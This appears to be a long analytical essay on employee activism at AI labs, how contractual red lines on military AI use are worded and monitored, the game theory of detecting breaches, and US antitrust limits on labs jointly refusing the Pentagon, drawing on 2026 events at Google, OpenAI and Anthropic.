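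Organisers rarely know their colleagues' thresholds, but they can start with a high target and try a lower one if that fails. A failed attempt doesn't expose anyone, although it may discourage people if they hear about it.

The contract removes the risk of signing early, but the employer can still punish everyone on the published list. The contract also doesn't make anyone resign. Each signatory might prefer the others to leave while they keep their own job, since one departure rarely changes the outcome. Employees could address this by giving the trustee resignation letters to deliver only if, say, 12% of key staff had submitted them and the lab then signed the contract. Executives would find these letters much harder to dismiss than a list of names, though they could still try to persuade people to come back.

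Employers could also divide their staff by paying some to stay, much as a buyer can divide suppliers. Suppose a lab has 200 key staff and 24 of them, or 12%, threaten to leave, which raises c from 1 to 3.4. If five accept a bonus to stay, the other 19 are only 9.5% of key staff, c falls to 2.9, and the lab is back in a prisoner's dilemma. The 19 then have less reason to leave, because leaving won't stop the contract.

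### What earlier campaigns achieved

The best-known campaigns differ in how many people signed, how hard they were to replace, and what they said they would do.

| Campaign | Signatures | Share of key staff | Stated consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Defense Initiative pledge, 1985–86 | About 6,500 | More than half the professors in the top 20 US physics departments | Signatories would refuse the programme's money | The programme continued |
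| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands | Unknown | None in the petition, but several people resigned | Google did not renew the contract |
| OpenAI ultimatum, November 2023 | More than 700 | Over 90% of all staff | Leaving for Microsoft | The board reinstated Sam Altman |
| Google petition to Jeff Dean, 2026 | About 250 | Unknown, but all from AI and research teams | None reported | Dean backed Anthropic in court, but Google signed |
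| Google letter to Sundar Pichai, 2026 | Over 600 | Unknown; about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce | None reported | Google signed |

The Strategic Defense Initiative was President Reagan's programme to build a shield against nuclear missiles. Academic scientists pledged neither to seek nor to accept its money, and each could keep that promise without an employer's permission. The pledge covered a large share of key university staff, but that wasn't enough to stop the programme because the government could use other suppliers. Weapons laboratories and defence companies did most of the work, and the programme's officials said they had more university applicants than they could fund. Congress gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, though it is hard to say how much the pledge contributed.

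Project Maven used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage for the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recounts that Google's leaders at first resisted their staff's objections, then decided not to renew the contract. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, very little to a company of Google's size, and the government wasn't threatening to blacklist a supplier that left. In the contract example, this means v and r were both small. If v is 2 and r is 0, any lab with c above 1 refuses the contract regardless of what its rivals do. Google didn't need reassurance from anyone, and other contractors took over the work.

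OpenAI's staff had far more leverage in 2023. After the board fired Altman on Friday 17 November, nearly everyone at the company threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and late the following Tuesday the board agreed to his return. In the example, c would rise by 18 if 90% of key staff left.

The OpenAI employees' letter is a poor guide to a dispute over a red line, however. Those employees were trying to save a company in which many of them owned shares, while staff who object to a contract are asking their employer to give up money. Some employees also told reporters afterwards that colleagues had pressed them to sign and that few people really wanted to work at Microsoft. Preference falsification can add signatures as well as suppress them. The board couldn't tell how many people were bluffing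 and had to decide in days.

Objections can also have an effect after a lab signs a contract. Nolan reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contract in February 2026 caused dissent among its staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The losses OpenAI had already suffered were enough to change some of the contract's wording. Staff objections were probably not the only cause, since customers were leaving too.

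### One participant's account of Google in 2026

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent several months trying to stop Google from making a similar deal. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is his own account of that effort. Readers can't check much of it because he describes private conversations only in outline.

Turner thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary engineers resigned, because AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. In terms of the contract example, he was betting that Dean's departure would add more to c than the departure of 100 ordinary engineers.

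Turner also chose not to rely on a larger group of senior staff because, he argues, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could have offered each of them a $15 million bonus to stay. He thinks the group would have collapsed once a few accepted, since none of them would have known how committed the others were. A plan built around one person avoids this problem, but it fails if that person decides not to act. Turner did arrange for several senior employees to back Dean if he took a stand.

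Turner organised the petition from Google's AI staff to show Dean that he had support. He had been posting arguments against the deal in an internal discussion channel, partly so that colleagues would know they weren't alone. One message got more than 125 heart reactions, and he privately contacted the people who had left them. About 250 people signed the petition within a day or two. A heart is an easy and deniable way to object, so even people who wouldn't object openly until many others had could leave one. Turner could then use the hearts to find the colleagues most likely to sign first.

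Dean had already signed a public pledge, in 2018, not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind and two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, signed it too. Turner believed that the pledge required Dean to leave if Google gave the Pentagon its models without restrictions. But the pledge didn't say what signatories would do if their employer made such a deal, and a signatory could argue that selling a general-purpose model isn't the same as supporting a weapon. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner rejects this argument as a reason to stay silent. He thinks signatories who stayed should have explained how staying was consistent with the pledge or said that they no longer held it.

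On 9 March, Dean joined AI researchers from Google and OpenAI in signing an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, in support of Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. This went further than a petition had asked anyone to go in public. The signatories of the brief, which the nonprofit Protect Democracy organised, argued as experts that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate, although they worked for its competitors. Only 18 of them came from Google DeepMind, and Turner says he was responsible for eight of those signatures.

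The brief seems to have affected the Pentagon more than the longer petition did. Some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven, according to a New York Times report of 18 March that Turner quotes. A former official said the brief had added to their concerns, and that some in the administration feared Google would back out again. Employees usually aim their statements at executives or rivals, but in this case the Pentagon, a customer, was also reading them.

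A buyer with such doubts may offer less. In the contract example, if the buyer cuts v from 8 to below 6, a lab with c = 1 no longer gains by signing while its rival refuses. Losing just over 10% of key staff has the same effect. But the buyer can instead ask for terms that make it harder for the supplier to interfere. Google's eventual contract gave the company no veto over lawful government decisions and required it to help adjust its safety filters on request. A nervous buyer would ask for such terms, but there is no evidence that officials wanted them because of the brief.

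Throughout March, senior managers at Google told Turner that the leadership would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. He disagreed, and wrote a memo explaining why Google would probably give in. Anyone at OpenAI with friends at Google could have heard either prediction from someone well informed, so rivals would have learned less from Google's staff than they might have hoped.

Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, so that an executive who wanted to resist would have something specific to demand. Over lunch on 17 March, he suggested that Dean lead the proposed review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, referred the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. In late April, over 600 employees signed the letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Google signed the deal anyway, and Turner found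 out from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter later reached about a thousand signatures. The researcher also said that many colleagues still hadn't heard of the deal because the company had never clearly told them.

Dean may have threatened to resign even though the contract contained no binding limits. Turner guesses that he didn't, since a threat would have secured at least some, but Pichai could have heard the threat and decided to accept the loss. OpenAI and xAI had already signed, and Anthropic's punishment had shown what could happen to a lab that refused. In the example, Google's c had to exceed 6 by then, and even Dean's departure may not have been enough.

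Dean left in August with three colleagues to start a company. He said Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them, which suggests Turner was right about how much Google valued Dean. But Turner notes that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon. Executives who don't think a contract caused a resignation have no reason to fear that the next contract will cause one.

Few people are known to have left because of the deal. Turner left on 9 June. That month, Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director, whom Turner identifies as René Mayrhofer, had said that management had lost its moral compass. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, covered Liguori's resignation in October. Others may have left quietly. An executive who had treated every signature on the April letter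 as a likely resignation would have greatly overestimated how many people would leave over the deal, and would presumably take the next letter less seriously. Turner similarly argues, about the 2018 pledge, that each commitment people fail to keep makes their next one worth less.

Project Maven was therefore a misleading precedent. By 2026, Google stood to gain more by signing and to lose more by refusing, so its staff needed to make signing much more damaging to the company. Their power to do so had probably fallen. Laura Nolan told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and that companies now hoped AI could replace engineers.

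Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes. Google's official reason was a lack of resources. A drone swarm is recognisably a weapon, but reviewers can't assess uses that a classified contract doesn't disclose.

### The union vote at DeepMind

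Some of DeepMind's London staff decided they needed more lasting leverage than letters. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Communication Workers Union members there voted in May on a bid for recognition, and 98% supported it. They wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old promise not to build AI for weapons. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was true of the wider staff. The union hasn't published how many members it has among the London staff, so we can't calculate what share of key staff the 98% represents.

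On 20 May, Google declined to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite, but offered talks through ACAS, a public mediation service (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The talks went badly, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith throughout and respected employees' right to decide.

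A ballot has an advantage over a letter because people vote in secret. The count should therefore come close to what Kuran calls their private preferences, and nobody has to be the first to speak out. But the ballot will measure how many staff want a union, and some may want one for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon.

Union recognition may not give employees a say over contracts either. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that, according to employees, the company now argues a union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. If Google is right, the union's influence over military work would depend mainly on what its members were willing to do together. They have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop working on products such as Gemini. A strike would hurt the employer less than losing the same people for good, but employees would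 also give up less by striking than by resigning, so executives have more reason to believe a threat to strike.

The strikers would also be harder to replace than most tech workers. Steinhorn's sources said DeepMind worries so much about losing researchers that it hasn't laid anyone off in years. This fits Laura Nolan's account if layoffs have weakened engineers in general but not the few hundred people who can build a leading model.

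About 1,200 people work in the London office, and Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that they would vote soon. A union there would make signing harder only for Google, while OpenAI and xAI could go on supplying the Pentagon as before. Bot Mutiny reports that the organisers hope staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in the UK will copy them. Steinhorn heard that some people at Anthropic are already interested.

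## How to word a red line so that a breach can be seen

DeepMind's researchers can strike over a broken red line only if they find out that Google has broken it, and rival labs have the same problem. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported that Google and OpenAI both say they have red lines against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost its place with the Pentagon over the same two uses. Yet the three companies' terms differ on nearly everything a rival would want to know.

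### One red line, three contracts

| | Anthropic's military usage policy | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control; intentional domestic surveillance | Possibly nothing: the system "should not" serve either purpose without human oversight |
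| Who decides | In practice the military, which alone saw the uses | The law, Pentagon policy and, OpenAI says, its own safety software | The government; Google has no veto over lawful operations |
| Who can check | Nobody at Anthropic | OpenAI, through its software and cleared staff | Probably nobody at Google |
| What follows a breach | A contract claim, if Anthropic found out | OpenAI says it could end the contract | No published remedy |

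Anthropic's wording is the shortest and the strictest. Neither of its two prohibitions depends on what the law allows, so the Pentagon couldn't have loosened them by changing its own rules. But short phrases leave hard cases unresolved. *Aligning Anthropic* recounts a reported exchange about whether the military could use Claude to stop a missile heading for the United States. Amodei apparently said the two sides would work it out, and later offered an exception for missile defence. *Aligning Anthropic* objects that anyone could think of a dozen more such cases, and asks whether the parties would keep making exceptions one at a time.

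OpenAI's public red line is that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Under the clause it published, the Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct" them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause does not forbid that use where no such requirement exists.

OpenAI's first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The wording it added on 2 March is much better. The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Pentagon accepts that this covers deliberate tracking with purchased data. But an analyst who loads a foreign dataset and finds thousands of Americans in it could still say this was unintentional. OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security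 Agency, won't use the service without a new agreement. That may be the most useful promise for a rival lab, because somebody may notice a new agreement.

Only press reports describe Google's terms. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a passage in which the two sides state that they don't intend the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that it "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". Turner argues that "should not" binds nobody, and OpenAI's amendment uses the firmer "shall not". The oversight condition also seems to apply to both uses, so mass surveillance might be acceptable if a human supervised it. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

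### Lawful on which day?

OpenAI says its contract locks in today's rules on surveillance and weapons, even if the government later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law on the day of signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that a court would apply the law on the day of use. Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar*, a 1996 case about savings banks whose contracts required them to follow "all applicable statutes". The Supreme Court took this to include statutes that Congress passed later. Lawyers use a "freezing clause" to fix the law at a certain date, and OpenAI's published text doesn't have one. The text cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but only to describe what the directive requires.

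Some of their other cases are weaker evidence. In one, the Court let a railway stop honouring free lifetime passes because Congress had since banned free passes. A new law can make a promise illegal to keep. But if the government relaxed its rules on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could still legally keep a stricter promise to a supplier. OpenAI could have asked for a flat prohibition that didn't mention the law, which is roughly what Anthropic wanted.

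*All Lawful Use* points out that the Pentagon can't change the law but can change its own policies at will. OpenAI's weapons clause relies on both, so the Pentagon can change part of the clause's basis without Congress.

A breach would be hard to establish even if the rules never changed. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* notes that a customer limited to lawful purposes doesn't break the contract by doing something only arguably illegal, and that courts have decided too few national security cases for much of this conduct to be clearly illegal. The word "surveillance" also makes a breach hard to establish. OpenAI concluded from its talks that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* infers from the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful purpose" that the government considers it legal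 in some cases. Both could be right if people mean different things by the term.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government violated it. *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend* quotes Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, who points out that contractors usually can't terminate over a government breach. If OpenAI ended the contract and then lost in court, it might owe very large damages. Vague wording therefore makes it risky for the company to act even on a breach it has seen.

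### Who can see the model at work

Anthropic's wording was strict, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's limits were purely contractual and that it couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. The government version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software couldn't block anything. The Intercept reports that Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

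OpenAI's arrangement looks better, but it may not reveal every breach. OpenAI runs its models in its own cloud, along with classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious requests. It says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier examines a request, though, and what makes a use forbidden often lies outside it. For example, an instruction to match names with phone locations may look the same whether or not a judge has approved it. OpenAI's staff with security clearances might know more, but they couldn't tell its rivals or most of their own colleagues.

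OpenAI may not be free to block such a request. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that both sides in the Pentagon talks cared so much about the phrase "all legal use" because they believed it would make it illegal to design safety software that refuses legal requests. If they were right, "all lawful purposes" conflicts with "full discretion", and a rival can't tell which would prevail.

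Google's managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", which normally means that customers' requests go to the provider's own servers. Turner guesses that Google instead installs servers inside a sealed military network, where it can't see the requests. Employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April similarly warned that if Google took classified work, harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them," as Common Dreams reported.

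### What the records lawsuit turned up

Outsiders can't check the contracts either. In March, The Intercept (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor the government was releasing their contract. In July, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained to the Pentagon that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

The Intercept's freedom-of-information lawsuit yielded more than 400 pages on the four labs' contracts, many heavily redacted. OpenAI's February amendment has a blacked-out "System Oversight" section, and the Google and xAI documents have no equivalent. This is weak evidence about Google's and xAI's classified deals, because the government had not yet released the corresponding papers when The Intercept published in September.

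The lawsuit also produced a clause that neither side now accepts as final. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an amendment under which OpenAI would refine models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. A separate document signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an amendment with the same number. OpenAI says the clause comes from an early draft and that the company rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the amendment containing the clause was the signed version, retracted this within hours, and said days later that it wasn't final. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out everything under it.

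OpenAI may well be telling the truth, since the Pentagon also says the phrase appears in no active contract. But a rival checking whether OpenAI had kept its word would have waited more than six months for these papers and still couldn't have told a breach from a filing error.

### What a late discovery costs

In the repeated contract example with c = 1, the threat of retaliation deters a breach if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5, assuming the rival finds out about the breach after one year.

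Suppose a breach takes k years to discover. The cheat gets 2 in each of those years and −2 in every later one, whereas refusing would get it 0. Cheating is no better than refusing if δᵏ is at least one half, so δ must be at least 0.71 if discovery takes two years, 0.84 if it takes four and 0.93 if it takes ten. If labs value next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's, deterring cheating requires at least a 56% chance of another contract each year when discovery takes one year, and 93% when it takes four.

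Random inspections help even if they usually miss the breach. If an auditor has a one-in-four chance of exposing it each year, δ has to be at least 0.8. This threshold is slightly lower than when discovery is certain but takes four years, because the auditor might catch the cheat in the first year.

Inspectors and journalists can also raise false alarms. In a 1984 paper on cartels, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled firms that have agreed to restrict output but can see only the market price. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or just that demand is weak. When the price falls low enough, the firms stop restricting output for a while, even though nobody has cheated. If they ignored low prices, cheating would be profitable.

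Labs that watch one another through leaks are in a similar position. A rival that read about "minimal refusal rates" in September could have concluded that OpenAI had given up its red lines. If there is a 10% chance each year of a false alarm that ends cooperation for good, cooperation among honest labs has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. The labs could forgive the first suspicious report, but a cheating lab could then breach a red line once without being punished.

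### Where to draw the line

A red line can also fail because nobody knows exactly where it is. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a related problem in a 2012 experiment about dangerous climate change, in which students in groups of ten could buy chips to prevent a disaster. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. The students could first announce targets and nonbinding pledges.

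In one version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips. If each member buys 15, anyone who buys one fewer saves €1 and loses €15, so nobody wants to cheat. In another version, the number needed was equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200. Within that range, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 return, a €1 chip is worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group, so uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

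Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Groups that didn't know it typically bought fewer than 100 chips, too few to have any chance of avoiding the disaster, and gave much less than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg found in a 2014 follow-up that groups often still succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was narrow, so a threshold doesn't have to be exact.

"Without appropriate human oversight" leaves a very wide range of places where the line could fall. A lab can have humans review strikes a little faster, then faster again, and each step only slightly raises the chance that its rivals will call it a breach. The lab then faces the same temptation as a student in the experiment deciding whether to buy one more chip. The comparison is loose, since chance set the danger point in the experiment and labs can argue about theirs.

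The April letter from Google's staff drew a much clearer line when it asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Rivals could quickly see a breach of that line, because the press reported Google's deal almost as soon as the company signed it. A line about how the military uses a model might take years to check. But a lab that refuses all classified work also gives up work it has no objection to, such as translation or logistics. Turner signed the letter but thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

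A number can also make a line clear. Axios reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" so that people have time to think before an AI weapon acts. An auditor could check compliance from a log, but the military could comply by having an operator wait five seconds and click without considering the decision.

In an interview that Turner quotes, Demis Hassabis objected that people who write bright-line principles years ahead will probably draw them in the wrong places. He may be right, and a lab should be able to move a line that turns out to be foolish. If it announces the change publicly in advance, its rivals can still tell a revision from a breach.

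### Turner's draft

Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for Google, meant to permit most military work but still catch the uses he objected to. He has since published a version for any company, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, with two main prohibitions that he calls Standards.

Under the first red line, the company's AI can't be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person makes an independent judgment about each attack. Having a human nominally in charge isn't enough if the system produces targets faster than anyone can assess them. Turner exempts automatic defences against incoming weapons, which covers the missile scenario that caused difficulty in Anthropic's talks.

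The second prohibits using bulk data to profile anyone who isn't already under investigation based on specific facts about them. It covers purchased data and data on Americans that an agency picks up by accident, so it closes the gap left by the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's amendment.

Turner ties these rules to where the model runs. Work that touches either Standard must run on systems where the company can monitor use and suspend service within 72 hours. The company supplies only narrow models to sealed networks, for jobs such as translation, with other abilities removed. If a customer insists on "all lawful use", the company asks for the legal memoranda behind the intended uses, and a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides checks compliance.

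Inside the company, a seven-person review body judges each sensitive contract. It can't block contracts, and the chief scientist or chief executive may overrule its findings, but all AI staff get an annual report on how often that happened. Employees can also ask about their own project and refuse to work on it if leadership has overruled a finding against it. Staff who want to strike or resign over a breach would then know when one had occurred.

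Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected these terms. xAI would still have supplied its model. But Turner argues that Google could have walked away, and that if it had shown independence earlier, it might have built a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Pentagon would be even less likely to accept the 72-hour suspension now, because the White House told agencies in its June memorandum to make sure no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. The buyer could also stall the audit by never agreeing on an auditor.

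The wording also has weaknesses. Turner's reviewers would decide case by case whether human control was "appropriate", weighing factors such as the time allowed per decision. That makes the rule harder to evade than a five-second minimum, but two honest reviewers could disagree about the same system. The scheme also depends heavily on the chief scientist, who appoints the reviewers and can remove them. Turner had Jeff Dean in mind for this role, but Dean left Google in August. The draft covers such a departure by passing the chief scientist's powers under the scheme to the head of the review body.

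For rival labs, the main problem with the draft is that they wouldn't see the findings. The company's lawyers would keep them confidential, and the annual report would go only to staff, so OpenAI would learn that Google had overruled its reviewers only if somebody leaked it. The auditor could fix this by publishing one sentence each quarter on whether each lab had kept its red line. Even that might be difficult in classified work. Turner says the government has no authority to classify a company's own unclassified judgment of whether its product meets its standards, but the Pentagon would probably dispute that.

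## What competition, labour and free-speech law allow

Some of the devices that make a declaration more convincing also make it legally riskier. US competition law lets a company turn a customer away, but usually forbids competitors to agree to do it. If an auditor told every lab each quarter whether its rivals had kept their red lines, the reports would reassure a lab that wanted to refuse a customer, but a lawyer could also use them as evidence that the labs were acting together.

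### Refusing alone and refusing together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade" but doesn't apply to a company acting alone. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a seller's right to choose its customers, as long as it isn't trying to build a monopoly. Anthropic could therefore refuse the Pentagon's terms without breaking antitrust law. If Google had read Anthropic's statement and refused the next day for its own reasons, that would have been lawful too, because similar conduct doesn't by itself amount to an agreement.

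If the two labs had agreed to refuse, the Pentagon could have sued them as an injured buyer for three times its losses. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) rules out most of the defence labs would presumably offer, that they had agreed for the sake of safety. The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that nobody can justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that anyone who wants an exception should ask Congress. A lab that blamed competition for driving everyone to accept dangerous contracts would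 make much the same argument as the engineers.

In 1983 about 100 lawyers did most of the court-appointed defence work for poor people in Washington, D.C., at $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. They agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more, and the city gave in within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even if the lawyers' cause was good, and didn't require proof that they had power over the market. They could lobby the city and publicise their complaint, but they couldn't jointly withhold their services to raise their own pay.

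A joint refusal can be illegal even when it has little to do with fees, so labs may not be able to defend theirs by pointing out that they lose money when they refuse a contract. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers who relied on X-rays alone would make bad decisions about treatment. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason and still ruled against them, because customers were entitled to see whether any dentist would offer what they wanted. The Pentagon could likewise argue that it is entitled to see whether any lab would accept a contract without red lines.

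The labs' best precedent is *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Black residents of a Mississippi county began boycotting white merchants in 1966 to demand racial equality, and the merchants won about $1.25 million in state court. The Supreme Court reversed the award, holding that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. When the Washington lawyers cited this case, the Court answered that the Mississippi boycotters had sought no special advantage for themselves.

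A lab could make the same argument, up to a point. But the people in Mississippi were customers and citizens, while the labs would be competitors withholding what they sell, and the agreement would protect each of them from being undercut by the others. The Supreme Court hasn't decided a case in which competitors jointly gave up profitable sales for a political reason, so a lab would take a legal risk by becoming the first test case.

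### "We will if they will"

A conditional promise is legally awkward because it invites a rival to respond. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, one of two companies that dominated newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a public call that it would stop undercutting its rival to win the rival's customers, but would resume the price war if the rival kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude, though it didn't allege that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled in 2006.

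*Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000) is even closer to the labs' problem. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us wanted manufacturers to stop selling their best-known toys to discount warehouse clubs. No manufacturer wanted to give up those sales while its competitors kept them, so the retailer went from one to another, passing on assurances that the others would stop too. The manufacturers were in something like an assurance game, and a federal appeals court treated the assurances as evidence of an illegal agreement when it upheld the finding that they had joined a boycott.

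| What the labs or their staff do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One lab announces a red line and gives its reasons | Lawful |
| Other labs decide separately and announce their own | Lawful, though someone may allege a secret agreement |
| One lab promises to refuse if named rivals do | Risky even if nobody replies, and probably an agreement if a rival accepts |
| Labs file matching promises or deposits with a trustee | An agreement, which a court would probably condemn |
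| Labs jointly ask Congress to ban the use | Protected as petitioning |
| Staff at several labs write to their employers | Generally lawful, unless they carry assurances between executives |

The matching documents that solved the prisoner's dilemma in theory would therefore be close to a written admission of collusion. Employees who organise a letter should ask companies to reply in public and shouldn't pass private answers from one company to another.

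Courts also ask whether a company's conduct would have made sense without an agreement. In the contract example, a lab with a signing cost of c = 7 refuses whatever its rival does. A lab with c = 4 refuses only if it expects its rival to refuse. This looks more suspicious, although predicting a rival's decision is not the same as agreeing on it. Such a lab would be wise to record its reasons for refusing before it hears from anyone else.

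Fear of a lawsuit can break up an agreement before anyone sues. At c = 4, a lab gets 0 if both refuse and −1 if it signs alone. If it believes there is a 20% chance that refusing by agreement will cost it 6 in damages, its expected payoff from joint refusal falls to −1.2, so it does better by signing alone.

### Permission to cooperate

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers who sued over the alleged slowdown pact in September 2026. Informal encouragement from officials offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known of it and approved. Labs that signed the White House accord in September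 should probably not treat the president's praise as an exemption.

Companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security. Sharing such information is much easier to defend than jointly refusing a customer, because each company can still sell whatever it likes.

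Congress could exempt a particular kind of safety agreement from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. The president already has a similar power under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. That defence might cover a joint slowdown. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to sponsor a boycott against itself, particularly under the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.

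The EU has a similar prohibition in Article 101 of its main treaty, but it exempts agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefits and the restriction is necessary. In 1999 the European Commission let makers of washing machines agree to stop producing the least efficient models. The Commission's 2023 guidelines allow some "sustainability" agreements, a term that includes human rights, but they don't mention AI safety. European labs might have a better argument than American ones, but a joint refusal to supply a defence ministry would still be legally risky.

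### Who may say no to the government?

About a hundred lawyers made Washington's city government spend money it had chosen not to. If every capable lab refused the Pentagon, a handful of executives could similarly deny the armed forces something that the president wants and Congress has not forbidden. Their refusal would come close to a veto, because the government could not go to another lab as it can when only one refuses.

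The appeals court that ruled for the Pentagon in September took a similar view of who should decide. The majority stated that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

A company that refuses to sell something is not governing, because Congress can pass a law that compels supply, and the Pentagon can train its own models or use ones that anybody can download. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

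This reply is convincing for one lab with two narrow red lines. It weakens as more labs join and the lines broaden, because replacing every leading model could take years, and labs could use the same power against a policy they merely disliked. A better way for labs to act together is to lobby for a law, which competitors have been free to do since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), even if the law limits competition. If Congress banned a use, no lab would have to worry about a rival accepting it, and voters could remove the people who made the decision.

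### What protects employees

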